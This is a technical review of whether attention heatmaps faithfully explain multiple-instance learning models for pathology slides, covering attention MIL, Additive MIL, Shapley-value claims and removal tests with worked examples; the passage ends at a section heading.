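# Attention maps and faithful explanation in multiple-instance learning models

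## Labels for whole bags, attention weights, and what makes an explanation faithful

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is a form of machine learning in which each training label applies to a whole collection of items, called a bag, and the individual items, called instances, have no labels. MIL has become a standard way to analyse whole-slide images, which are scans of the tissue slides that pathologists use to diagnose cancer. The slide is the bag, and the small patches cut from it are the instances. Many of these models compute a weight for every patch, and researchers commonly colour the slide by weight and present the result as an explanation of the model's output. Whether the coloured slide explains the output depends on how the model uses the weights and on what an explanation has to achieve.

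### The original rule and where it fails

In a 2008 review of multiple-instance learning, Boris Babenko used key chains to illustrate the problem. Several people each carry a chain with a few keys. Some of them can get into a certain room and others can't, but nobody has recorded which key opens the door. The task is to find that key or, less ambitiously, to predict which chains will get their owners in. Thomas Dietterich and colleagues introduced the term "multiple-instance learning" in the 1990s for a drug-research problem with the same structure. A molecule can take many shapes and has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target, but chemists could measure only whether the molecule worked.

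Both cases obey one rule: a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. If $y_k$ is the hidden label of instance $k$, either 0 or 1, then the bag label is

$$Y = \max_k \, y_k .$$

Under this rule, every instance in a negative bag is negative, but a positive label means only that at least one instance is positive, without identifying which.

Pathology suits this arrangement because a diagnosis for a whole slide is much easier to get than labels for all its patches. A slide can contain billions of pixels, and Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* that having pathologists annotate every patch is prohibitively expensive. Cancer detection also fits the rule well, since slides from cancer patients usually contain both tumour and normal patches, while slides from healthy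 patients contain only normal ones.

Many newer tasks do not fit the original rule. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (2026), Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues list models that predict survival, genetic alterations and microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair), some of which pathologists cannot reliably read off a slide. No single patch has the property "this patient will die within five years". The outcome may depend on how much tumour there is, how many immune cells surround it and how the two are arranged. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore drop the maximum and assume only that some unknown function connects the bag to its label. *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022) suggests that "weakly supervised learning" may be a better name for such cases. Under the original rule, every patch has a correct label, at least in principle, so one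 can check a heatmap against it, but patches have no such label for survival.

### From patches to a prediction

A typical pipeline first cuts the slide into non-overlapping patches, often thousands of them. A patch encoder, a network pretrained on other images, then turns each patch into a vector of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_k$. Developers usually freeze the encoder because training it with the rest would take too much graphics memory, according to *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model* (2025). They train only an aggregator, which combines the patch vectors into one slide vector $\mathbf{z}$, and a prediction head, often a single linear layer, which turns $\mathbf{z}$ into the output. In classification, the head produces a logit for each class, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability.

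Early aggregators mostly took the maximum or the mean of the patch vectors, operations with nothing in them to train. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced them with a weighted average whose weights come from a small neural network:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \mathbf{h}_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k^\top)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j^\top)\}} .$$

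Training sets the matrix $\mathbf{V}$ and the vector $\mathbf{w}$. The product $\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k^\top$ gives linear combinations of the patch's features, the hyperbolic tangent squeezes each of them to between −1 and 1, and $\mathbf{w}$ combines them into one raw score. The exponentials make the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to one, so that a slide with more patches does not get a larger slide vector. If three patches have raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

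Ilse and colleagues worried that the hyperbolic tangent is close to a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which would limit the relations that the network could learn. Their gated version adds a second matrix $\mathbf{U}$:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top (\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k^\top) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_k^\top))\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top (\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j^\top) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_j^\top))\}} .$$

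The sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sigm}$, returns values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so each gate value controls how much of the matching feature passes through. Both kinds of model are called attention MIL.

Training adjusts the attention weights only to help predict the slide label, and no term in the standard training objective measures how well they explain the prediction. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* that a patch's vector and raw score in these equations depend on that patch alone. The rest of the slide affects the patch's attention weight only through the denominator, so moving the patch to another slide changes its weight but not its raw score.

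Later aggregators dropped this independence to use relations between patches. A Transformer layer compares every pair of patches and mixes information from the others into each patch's vector. A Mamba layer treats the patches as a sequence and carries information along it, using computation that grows only linearly with the number of patches. Attention pooling is then applied to the Mamba layer's output. After either kind of layer, the vector at one patch's position may hold information from the far side of the slide.

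### From weights to a heatmap

To draw their maps, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights of each image so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1,

$$a'_k = \frac{a_k - \min(\mathbf{a})}{\max(\mathbf{a}) - \min(\mathbf{a})},$$

and multiplied each patch by the result. On images of colon tissue, the bright patches largely coincided with the epithelial cells that defined a positive bag, although training had used only image-level labels. Ilse and colleagues were fairly careful about what this meant. They described the weights as a proxy for the scores that an instance classifier would give. The recipe has hardly changed since: the maps in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) use the same linear rescaling within each slide, followed by a pathologist's review.

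Rescaling hides how much the attention weights differ. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches and every weight lies between 0.00009 and 0.00011. The model then computes nearly a plain average, yet the map still runs from the coldest colour to the hottest. Hashimoto and colleagues train a variant that passes each raw score through a sigmoid before the exponential, so no patch can outweigh another by more than a factor of about 2.7. A rescaled map of those weights would not show this limit.

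Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe two main uses of heatmaps. The first is to check that a model relies on tissue features that experts recognise and has not learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease, such as a difference in staining between hospitals. The second is to look for new tissue markers. For instance, researchers have used heatmaps to search for visible signs of a gene-expression signature associated with response to immunotherapy. In both cases the reader uses the heatmap to draw a conclusion about how the model works, but in the search for new markers there is no correct map to compare it with.

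### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) clearly distinguished the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language models, and criticized researchers for often conflating them. Pathology has its own terms for much the same contrast. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, use "causal validity" for whether changing a highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically useful understanding.

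Most checks on attention heatmaps measure plausibility. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026), for example, sets the attention map of a lung cancer slide beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour. A map can match such an outline and still mislead the pathologist into approving a bad model. Suppose the cancer slides in a training set tend to carry a spot of surgical ink. The attention network gives most of the weight to tumour patches and a little to the inked one, but the prediction head barely responds to the tumour vectors and responds very strongly to the ink. The map would match the pathologist's outline almost perfectly, even though the model would still predict cancer with the tumour removed and would change its prediction if the ink were removed instead.

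For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. If people could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Expert annotations don't help either, because they mark the evidence for the correct answer, while a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the model's wrong reason. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful the worst case, such as one that persuades a judge to trust a prediction of reoffending by giving reasons the model never used.

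They also thought it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it goes wrong, and researchers had learned little from a long run of counterexamples about which methods were good enough for which purposes. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Heatmaps suit this approach because they indicate which parts of the input matter more, and researchers can test this by removing those parts and measuring how the output changes.

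### The 2019 dispute over text models

Text models used attention to weight words before MIL models used it, in much the same way, to weight patches, and researchers also displayed those word weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, so the vector at each word can carry information from all the others. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient, which is how much the output moves when the word's input changes slightly, and the change in output when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On seven text-classification datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08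 to 0.47.

Jain and Wallace then found that different weights would often have produced the same output. In one negative film review, the model had put a high weight on "waste", but another set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same output, 0.01. They reasoned that the two words could not both be what made the model classify the review as negative, so a map of either set would mislead.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero in trained models, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and recorded when the predicted class changed. In their recurrent models with two levels of attention, zeroing the single largest weight left the predicted class unchanged in at least 84 per cent of test documents on every dataset. They also removed items one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by gradient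 usually required fewer removals than ranking by attention. For every model whose encoder let words influence one another, documents where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy but still somewhat useful guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument based on the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives one text at a time, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The existence of a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. A film review in the data has 179 words on average and the output is a single number,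 so there are many ways to reach the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests. In the simplest, they retrained the model with all weights equal. On two news datasets the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, and they concluded that datasets on which attention helps so little cannot be used to test claims about it. In the second, they repeated training from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. In the third, they trained an adversarial model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded, but its weights could not be made to differ as much as in the text-by-text search. In the fourth, they used each set of weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately. On film reviews that model scored 0.905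 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original weights evidently contained real information about the words while the adversary's did not, although the two did equally well on a dataset of anaemia patients.

So the reply defended attention as a source of information but did not establish that it is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the adversarial models should worry anyone seeking the one true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg later attributed part of the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Neither assumption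 is obviously true of neural networks. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

### Which arguments apply to tissue slides

Hashimoto and colleagues cite all three papers, the reply included, as grounds for doubting attention maps in pathology. The doubts transfer only in part.

The objection about mixing transfers least well to attention MIL, which encodes each patch separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that their recurrent encoder caused the weak correlations, because it computes each weight from a vector that many words have influenced, while the map assigns that weight to one word. When they encoded each word separately, the average τ with gradients on the same seven datasets rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Some of that agreement is built in, because they computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, and in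 so simple a model each word's gradient then contains its own weight as a factor. The leave-one-out measure does not have this flaw, and its correlation with attention was also higher, by about 0.375 on average. Serrano and Smith saw the same pattern. Without an encoder, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. The objection applies fully to Transformer and Mamba aggregators, because they do not encode each patch separately.

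Substitute attention weights that give the same output are weaker evidence against attention maps for slides than they first appear. Thousands of patches feed one logit, so such weights are even easier to find than with 179 words, and by Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning their existence then tells us very little. The attention network also scores each patch from its vector alone, so two nearly identical tumour patches will in practice get nearly identical raw scores, and the model could not have produced a substitute map that gives all the weight to one and none to the other.

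The equal-weights test, however, applies directly, and the 2018 paper already contains the results it needs. On 58 breast cancer images, Ilse and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.741 with plain averaging, 0.745 with attention and 0.755 with gated attention, differences smaller than the standard errors. On 100 colon images, attention raised accuracy from 0.860 to 0.904. Whatever tissue it highlights, a map of the breast model's weights therefore shows a component that was hardly needed for the task.

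Slides can also contain redundant evidence. Serrano and Smith thought that erasing the top item so rarely changed a decision partly because documents are repetitive, so any one of several sentences may be enough. A tumour can fill hundreds of patches, so removing only the highest-attention patch will often change nothing even if the map is faithful. Removal tests on slides therefore have to remove many patches at once.

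One finding applies fully to attention MIL. Even in the models that encoded each word separately, multiplying the attention weight by its gradient often identified a smaller decisive set of words than the weight did alone. The weight sets how much of a vector goes into the average, and the gradient adds information about how the rest of the model uses that vector. A map of attention weights omits this information, including whether a patch raises or lowers the cancer logit. Because attention weights are always positive, a patch that lowers the logit can be as red on the map as one that raises it.

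## Why a high attention weight is not a large contribution: the Additive MIL case

*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) gives four reasons why an attention weight is a poor guide to how much a patch contributes to the prediction. Its example is a model that classifies slides as benign, suspicious or malignant.

A high attention weight shows that the head may depend on a patch, but the patch may not support the predicted class. On a malignant slide, the model may give high weights to normal tissue because the head uses it for contrast, and a reader could mistake that tissue for the reason behind the diagnosis. Weights also have no sign, so benign tissue that closely resembles cancer may get a high weight as evidence against malignancy. Each patch gets one weight for all three diagnoses, so a bright region may matter for any of them. Weights also don't show how patches combine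 in the head, where two tumour patches with moderate weights may together be enough for a malignant prediction.

Javed and colleagues call a high weight necessary but not sufficient for attributing a prediction to a patch. But they also say that patches with low weights can be important, so a high weight is not necessary either. Whether the objection about combination holds depends on the head. They describe a head with non-linear layers, but many pathology models use a single linear layer, so their logit is already a sum over patches. The other three objections apply to those models in full.

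### Bright patches on healthy slides

The attention weights on each slide sum to one, so on a slide without a tumour the model has to spread the same total over normal tissue, and some patches will get more than others. After the usual rescaling, the heatmap shows the highest-weighted patch on a healthy slide in the same colour as the highest-weighted patch in a tumour.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) saw this in practice in *DTFD-MIL*. They trained an ordinary attention MIL model on Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph-node slides, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread there, and drew rescaled attention maps for parts of five slides. On the tumour-free slides, the maps always showed strong false-positive regions. Five slides are too few to show how strong the effect usually is, but any healthy slide whose weights are not all equal must have a hottest patch. The model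 may still classify such a slide correctly, because the head may treat the bright patches as evidence of normal tissue.

### Three patches worked through

A small example separates the weight from the quantities that people often take it to represent. Suppose the head is linear and has no bias, which is a constant added to the output. It multiplies the slide vector by a fixed vector $\mathbf{c}$, and the logit splits into one term per patch:

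$$L = \mathbf{c}\cdot\sum_k a_k\mathbf{h}_k = \sum_k a_k s_k, \qquad s_k = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{h}_k .$$

The score $s_k$ is the logit the model would produce if patch $k$ were the only patch in the bag, and the product $a_k s_k$ is the patch's contribution. Suppose a slide has three patches and a positive logit means cancer.

| Patch | Weight $a$ | Score $s$ | Contribution $as$ | Removal effect |
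|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective tissue | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.09 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.79 |
| Normal gland | 0.1 | −5 | −0.50 | +0.57 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.16, a marginal prediction of cancer. An attention map would show the connective tissue as the hottest patch, although it contributes a tenth as much as the tumour. The normal gland's negative contribution nearly cancels the tumour's, but the map would show the gland as the coldest patch.

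The last column takes one more step. When a patch leaves the bag, the raw attention scores of the others stay the same, but the softmax, the step that makes the weights sum to one, divides by a smaller total. Every remaining weight therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_k)$, and the new logit is $(L - a_k s_k)/(1-a_k)$. Subtracting the old logit gives the removal effect:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{L - a_k s_k}{1-a_k} - L = \frac{a_k\,(L - s_k)}{1-a_k} .$$

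For the connective tissue this is $0.6 \times (0.16 - 0.1)/0.4 = 0.09$. Removing this patch, the most attended one, raises the logit even though its contribution is positive, because its score of 0.1 is below the slide's weighted average of 0.16. A patch's contribution is positive whenever its score is above zero, but removing the patch lowers the logit only if its score is above the weighted average of the rest of the slide.

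The gap between a patch's contribution and the effect of removing it grows with the model's confidence. On a slide with a logit of 5, a patch that scores 3 makes a positive contribution, yet removing it raises the logit. The formula also applies to a group of patches if $a$ is their total weight and $s$ is their weighted average score. In the extreme case of the redundancy problem, all the attended patches on a slide have the same score, and removing any number of them short of all leaves the logit unchanged.

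If the head has a bias, one can move it into every patch's score without changing the logit, because the weights sum to one. This shifts the contributions and may turn a negative one positive, but the effect of removing a patch stays the same because $L - s_k$ does. Anyone who publishes a map of signed contributions therefore has to say whether the patch scores include the bias.

### Patch probabilities from an ordinary attention model

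Zhang and colleagues arrived at essentially the same contributions from another direction. They showed that attention MIL is a special case of an ordinary image classifier and borrowed a tool for such classifiers, Grad-CAM, which weights each image feature by how strongly the logit responds to it. For patch $k$ and class $c$ they compute a signal

$$g_k^c = \sum_d \beta_d^c\,\hat h_{k,d}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_k = a_k K\,\mathbf{h}_k,$$

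where $K$ is the number of patches, $d$ runs over the features and $\beta_d^c$ is the average gradient of the class logit with respect to feature $d$. With a linear head, each gradient is the head's own coefficient divided by $K$. The two factors of $K$ cancel, and the signal is exactly $a_k s_k^c$, the contribution to that class. A softmax over the classes then turns the signals into what Zhang and colleagues call the patch's probability.

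In their maps, most of the false-positive regions on healthy slides disappeared once they replaced attention with these probabilities, as one would expect of a quantity with a sign. The word "probability" can mislead, though, because the value depends on the other patches in the bag. If the tumour patch in the example has a signal of 0.60 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, its probability is 0.65, but the same patch alone in a bag would get 0.88. On a real slide with thousands of patches, most weights are tiny and most probabilities are close to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues left such values out of their figures as uninformative.

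They also used the probabilities for training, and the results give indirect evidence about what attention measures. Their method splits each slide at random into several smaller "pseudo-bags", picks features from each one and trains a second attention model on them. When they picked the patch with the highest tumour probability, the second model reached an AUC of 0.907 on Camelyon16. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Picking both the highest and the lowest patch raised this to 0.941, and picking the patch with the highest attention gave 0.945. The second model evidently benefited from evidence against a tumour. High attention seems to mark patches that are informative in either direction, which would make it good for selecting patches but misleading as a map of tumour evidence.

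### Additive MIL

Javed and colleagues changed the model so that its output is a sum by design. An attention model averages the patch vectors and applies the head $\psi$ once. Additive MIL applies the head to each weighted patch vector and sums the results:

$$\psi\Big(\sum_k a_k\mathbf{h}_k\Big) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_k \psi(a_k\mathbf{h}_k) .$$

The head returns one number per class for each patch, so each patch makes a separate positive or negative contribution to each class logit, and the contributions sum exactly to the logits. For a linear head without bias, the two formulas are the same, so an existing attention model already provides these contributions without modification. The change matters when the head contains a non-linear layer, because there is then no unique way to divide $\psi$ of an average among the patches. The idea comes from generalised additive models, which sum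 a separate function of each input.

Javed and colleagues draw a map for each class by passing the contributions through a sigmoid, so values above 0.5 are evidence for the class and values below 0.5 are evidence against it. One of their kidney slides contains two cancer subtypes side by side. Each region is positive for its own subtype and negative for the others, whereas an attention map shows both regions in a single colour.

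The additive maps also helped explain the model's mistakes. The model classified a slide of papillary kidney cancer as the chromophobe subtype. The attention map showed only that a piece of adrenal gland had high weights. The additive map showed that the gland raised the chromophobe logit, while the model correctly recognised the papillary tissue elsewhere on the slide. On a healthy Camelyon16 slide that the model called malignant, the positive contributions came from germinal centres, which are normal structures in a lymph node. Javed and colleagues found the same pattern in several other false positives.

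The signs in such maps can still be misread when there are more than two classes. The final softmax depends only on differences between logits, so in a three-class model, a patch that adds 2 to every logit would look strongly positive on all three maps but would not change any probability. If the head has bias terms, even a patch with almost no attention contributes the head's output for a zero vector, and the model adds this constant a thousand times on a slide with a thousand patches.

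A map of contributions also doesn't identify the tissue, so the reader has to. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) lists Additive MIL as one of only two inherently interpretable models for classifying whole slides, but describes its heatmaps as being of limited use to end users. For this reason, some later models sum over named concepts.

Models with built-in explanations have also been developed outside pathology. *Inherently interpretable time series classification via multiple instance learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) applies MIL to sequences of measurements, treating each series as a bag and its time points as instances. *CAR-MIL* (2026) cites this paper alongside Additive MIL.

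### What the change costs in accuracy

Javed and colleagues tested the change on three public datasets: 1,002 lung slides with two cancer subtypes, 966 kidney slides with three, and Camelyon16. On the lung slides, accuracy rose from 0.883 with attention MIL to 0.886 with the additive version, but AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.941. On the kidney slides, accuracy rose from 0.878 to 0.915 and AUC from 0.978 to 0.983. The gains were largest on Camelyon16, where accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.830 and AUC from 0.750 to 0.846. Javed and colleagues suggest that the additive constraint reduces overfitting, which is a danger with fewer than a thousand slides.

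Javed and colleagues' Camelyon16 results suggest that the additive model causes no large loss in performance, but they are much weaker evidence of a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.854 on the same test set with ordinary attention MIL, so the additive model's gain may only reflect a weak baseline. Javed and colleagues also reported no error bars, and the test set has just 129 slides.

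Other groups have found roughly the same. In *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024) report an AUC of 0.97 for attention MIL and 0.96 for the additive model at telling tumour from healthy tissue in 694 frozen lung slides. The additive model's attention was concentrated on a smaller part of the slide, which they traced to a different activation function in its attention layer. Putting the original attention layer back left the AUC at 0.96.

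Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond accuracy*, trained each model from five random starting points. The additive model and attention MIL performed almost equally well on Camelyon16 (0.86 and 0.85), but the additive model did worse on breast cancer slides with two subtypes, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.95.

### Agreement with pathologists' outlines

Javed and colleagues also asked a pathologist to outline all the cancer in the Camelyon16 test slides. They drew a map of attention weights and a map of contributions from the same additive model, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the highest-scoring patches are mostly tumour and include most of the tumour. Contributions scored 0.42 and attention weights 0.36. At the best threshold for each map, the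 F1 scores were 0.47 and 0.43. The contributions did better, but neither map matched the outlines closely.

Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues ran much the same comparison and got the opposite result. They used Camelyon16, CATCH (a collection of skin tumours from dogs), and the breast cancer slides, on which they outlined the tumours with a pathologist's help. The table gives the AUPRC of each map, with the model's slide-level AUC in brackets.

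| Model and what the map shows | Camelyon16 | CATCH | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL, attention weights | 0.59 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.82 (0.95) |
| Additive MIL, attention weights | 0.62 (0.86) | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.81 (0.91) |
| Additive MIL, patch scores | 0.48 (0.86) | 0.83 (0.98) | 0.80 (0.91) |
| Average of patch predictions, patch scores | 0.78 (0.58) | 0.85 (0.98) | 0.79 (0.98) |

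On Camelyon16, the additive patch scores matched the outlines less well than the same model's attention weights did, scoring 0.48 against 0.62. The gap was smaller on the dog tumours and almost disappeared on the breast slides. Javed and colleagues trained the patch encoder along with the rest of the model, while Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues froze an encoder trained on everyday photographs and used patches at a different magnification. Neither group tested which of these differences reversed the result.

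Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues call agreement with the outlines "reliability". Like other comparisons with annotations, this agreement measures plausibility, so we can't tell from either study's scores which map is more faithful. The stronger argument for the additive map is that its contributions sum to the logit in both studies.

Javed and colleagues also plot the summed contributions of each bag against its logit and get a straight line, while the median attention of the most attended patches has no relation to the logit. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the line is straight by construction. There is also no reason to expect attention weights to track the logit, since they sum to one whether it is high or low.

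### Are the contributions Shapley values?

The boldest claim in *Additive MIL* concerns Shapley values, which come from game theory. Several players earn a payoff together, and a player's Shapley value is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. With patches as players and the logit as the payoff,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big] .$$

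Here $F$ is the set of all patches, $S$ is a group that does not include patch $i$, and $V(S)$ is the logit for that group. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the patches in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values divide the whole payoff among the players by a fixed and fair rule, but computing them exactly generally requires evaluating every possible group of players. A slide with 795 patches, the average in the kidney data, has more than $10^{239}$ groups, so in practice researchers have to approximate. *Shapley Values-enabled Progressive Pseudo Bag Augmentation for Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2023), for instance, uses Shapley values to estimate how important each patch is before dividing a slide into pseudo-bags. A model that produced exact Shapley values in one pass would remove the need to approximate.

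Javed and colleagues state as a theorem that a patch's contribution in Additive MIL is proportional to its Shapley value, and they describe the two as equivalent without approximation. Whether this is true depends on how one chooses to define $V(S)$, the model's output when only the patches in $S$ are present.

One option is to compute the attention weights once, on the full slide, and drop the terms of the missing patches. The value of a group of patches is then the sum of their contributions. A patch adds the same amount to any group it joins, so its Shapley value equals its contribution and the theorem holds.

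A trained model instead recomputes the softmax for a smaller bag, so the remaining weights grow. The three-patch example tests the theorem in this case, because its linear head without a bias makes it an Additive MIL model. Without the connective tissue, the tumour and the gland give a logit of $(0.60-0.50)/0.4 = 0.25$, and the logits of the other groups are calculated in the same way. With the logit of an empty bag set to 0, the Shapley values are 0.52 for the connective tissue, 1.91 for the tumour and −2.27 for the gland, compared with contributions of 0.06, 0.60 and −0.50. Both sets add up to 0.16, but the Shapley values are between three and nine times as large in magnitude, so the two sets are not proportional. No other value for the empty bag makes them proportional.

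A patch's additive contribution and its Shapley value can even have opposite signs. If two patches have equal weights and scores of 1 and 5, their contributions are 0.5 and 2.5, but their Shapley values are −0.5 and 3.5. The weaker patch supports cancer on the additive map but counts against it under Shapley's rule, because it mostly dilutes the stronger patch's score.

So the equivalence holds only if the weights stay frozen at their full-slide values, and it fails if removing a patch means running the model without it. The mismatch is even greater for additive aggregators that mix information between patches, such as the Transformer-based model Javed and colleagues built, because removing a patch also changes the vectors of the others. A model could satisfy the theorem when patches are actually removed if it encoded them separately and did not make their weights sum to one, but its logit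 would then tend to grow with the number of patches.

Innani and colleagues recommend that anyone using Shapley-based explanations in pathology report the background data that stand in for missing features, since the accuracy of the result depends on them. The same advice applies to additive maps. An additive map exactly divides up the logit the model produced for a given bag, but it does not predict what the model would have done with less tissue.

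The contributions also add up only to each bag's logits, because Javed and colleagues classified several sampled bags per slide and chose the slide's final label by majority vote.

### Interactions between patches

A sum of patch terms cannot represent every rule. Suppose a slide is positive if it contains exactly one of two kinds of tissue. With fixed weights, either kind alone has to raise the logit from below zero to above it, so the two together raise it further and the model wrongly predicts a positive slide. A rule that requires both kinds is easier to represent, because each kind can supply half of the increase the logit needs. Survival may well involve interactions that a sum cannot represent. Immune cells beside a tumour may mean something different from the same cells on a slide where the tumour is too far away for them to reach, but a purely additive model that encodes patches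 separately has to give them the same score in both cases.

Recomputing attention loosens this restriction slightly, because each new patch changes the weights of the others. The Shapley result does not hold under this same dependence.

Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the additive constraint makes the model less expressive. They report that accuracy did not suffer and that they found no practical example of the limitation, though they allow that other datasets may contain one. This is a sound reply for the tasks they tested, but those tasks were unlikely to expose the limitation because a single patch is often enough to detect metastases or identify a cancer subtype. None of the three datasets involved predicting survival or treatment response.

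The drop that Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues saw on breast cancer is probably not the missing example. On the same slides, the plain average of patch predictions, which has no interactions between patches, had an AUC of 0.98, higher than attention MIL. Something else about the additive attention model must have caused the drop.

If a task needs interactions between patches, developers can put them before the head, as in the additive Transformer, or add them to the explanation. In the Transformer, the sum remains exact, but the model mixes information between patches, so a contribution no longer belongs only to the patch at that position. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg add interactions to the explanation instead. Their family of explanations starts from Shapley values and adds terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features,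 up to a chosen size. Such terms could show that two patches matter only together, but a slide with 1,000 patches has 499,500 pairs, which no heatmap can display.

### Averaging patch predictions

The simplest additive model has no attention and averages the probabilities it predicts for each patch, so every weight is $1/K$. If $L$ now stands for the average probability and $s_k$ for the probability of patch $k$, the removal effect is $(L - s_k)/(K-1)$. Patches with higher probabilities always have more negative removal effects, so contribution and removal rank the patches identically. The two rankings disagree in the three-patch example because the weights there are unequal.

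The method works poorly on small tumours. In Camelyon16 the cancer often fills less than 1 per cent of the slide, and a region of that size can raise the average probability by at most 0.01. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.528 for mean pooling on that dataset, barely better than guessing. On lung cancer, where tumours take up much more of the slide, mean pooling reached 0.901, against 0.941 for attention MIL.

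Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues nevertheless recommend averaging as a strong and trustworthy baseline, because its patch scores agreed best with the outlines overall. That advice is a problem on Camelyon16, where the averaging model's map had an AUPRC of 0.78, far above any attention map in their study, but its slide-level AUC was 0.58. Ranking the patches within a tumour slide is a different task from telling tumour slides from healthy ones. If differences in staining shift all the patch probabilities on a slide by a few hundredths, the patches can keep their order while a small tumour's effect on the average is lost. On the breast cancer slides, averaging did not reduce accuracy, and its map agreed with the outlines almost as well as the attention map did (0.79 against 0.82). When tumours are large, averaging can therefore give an accurate model whose patch scores directly determine the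 output. Some form of weighting is hard to avoid when tumours are small, and a useful map then has to show what the head does with the weighted patches.

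## Artificial bags in which the responsible instances are known

We can rarely tell from real slides whether an attention map is right, because nobody knows which patches the model should have used. A pathologist can outline a tumour, but the model may need only part of it or may rely on something else. Several different sets of patches may also each be enough for the prediction. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) trained an attention MIL model on BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides, and searched each validation slide for small sets of patches that, on their own, preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. For sets of eight patches, 73 per cent of the slides had at least two such sets with no patch in common.

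To build artificial bags, researchers choose the rule that gives each bag its label and fill the bags with instances whose role they know. They train the model on the bag labels alone, then compare its attention map with the known roles of the instances.

### Accurate models with misleading attention

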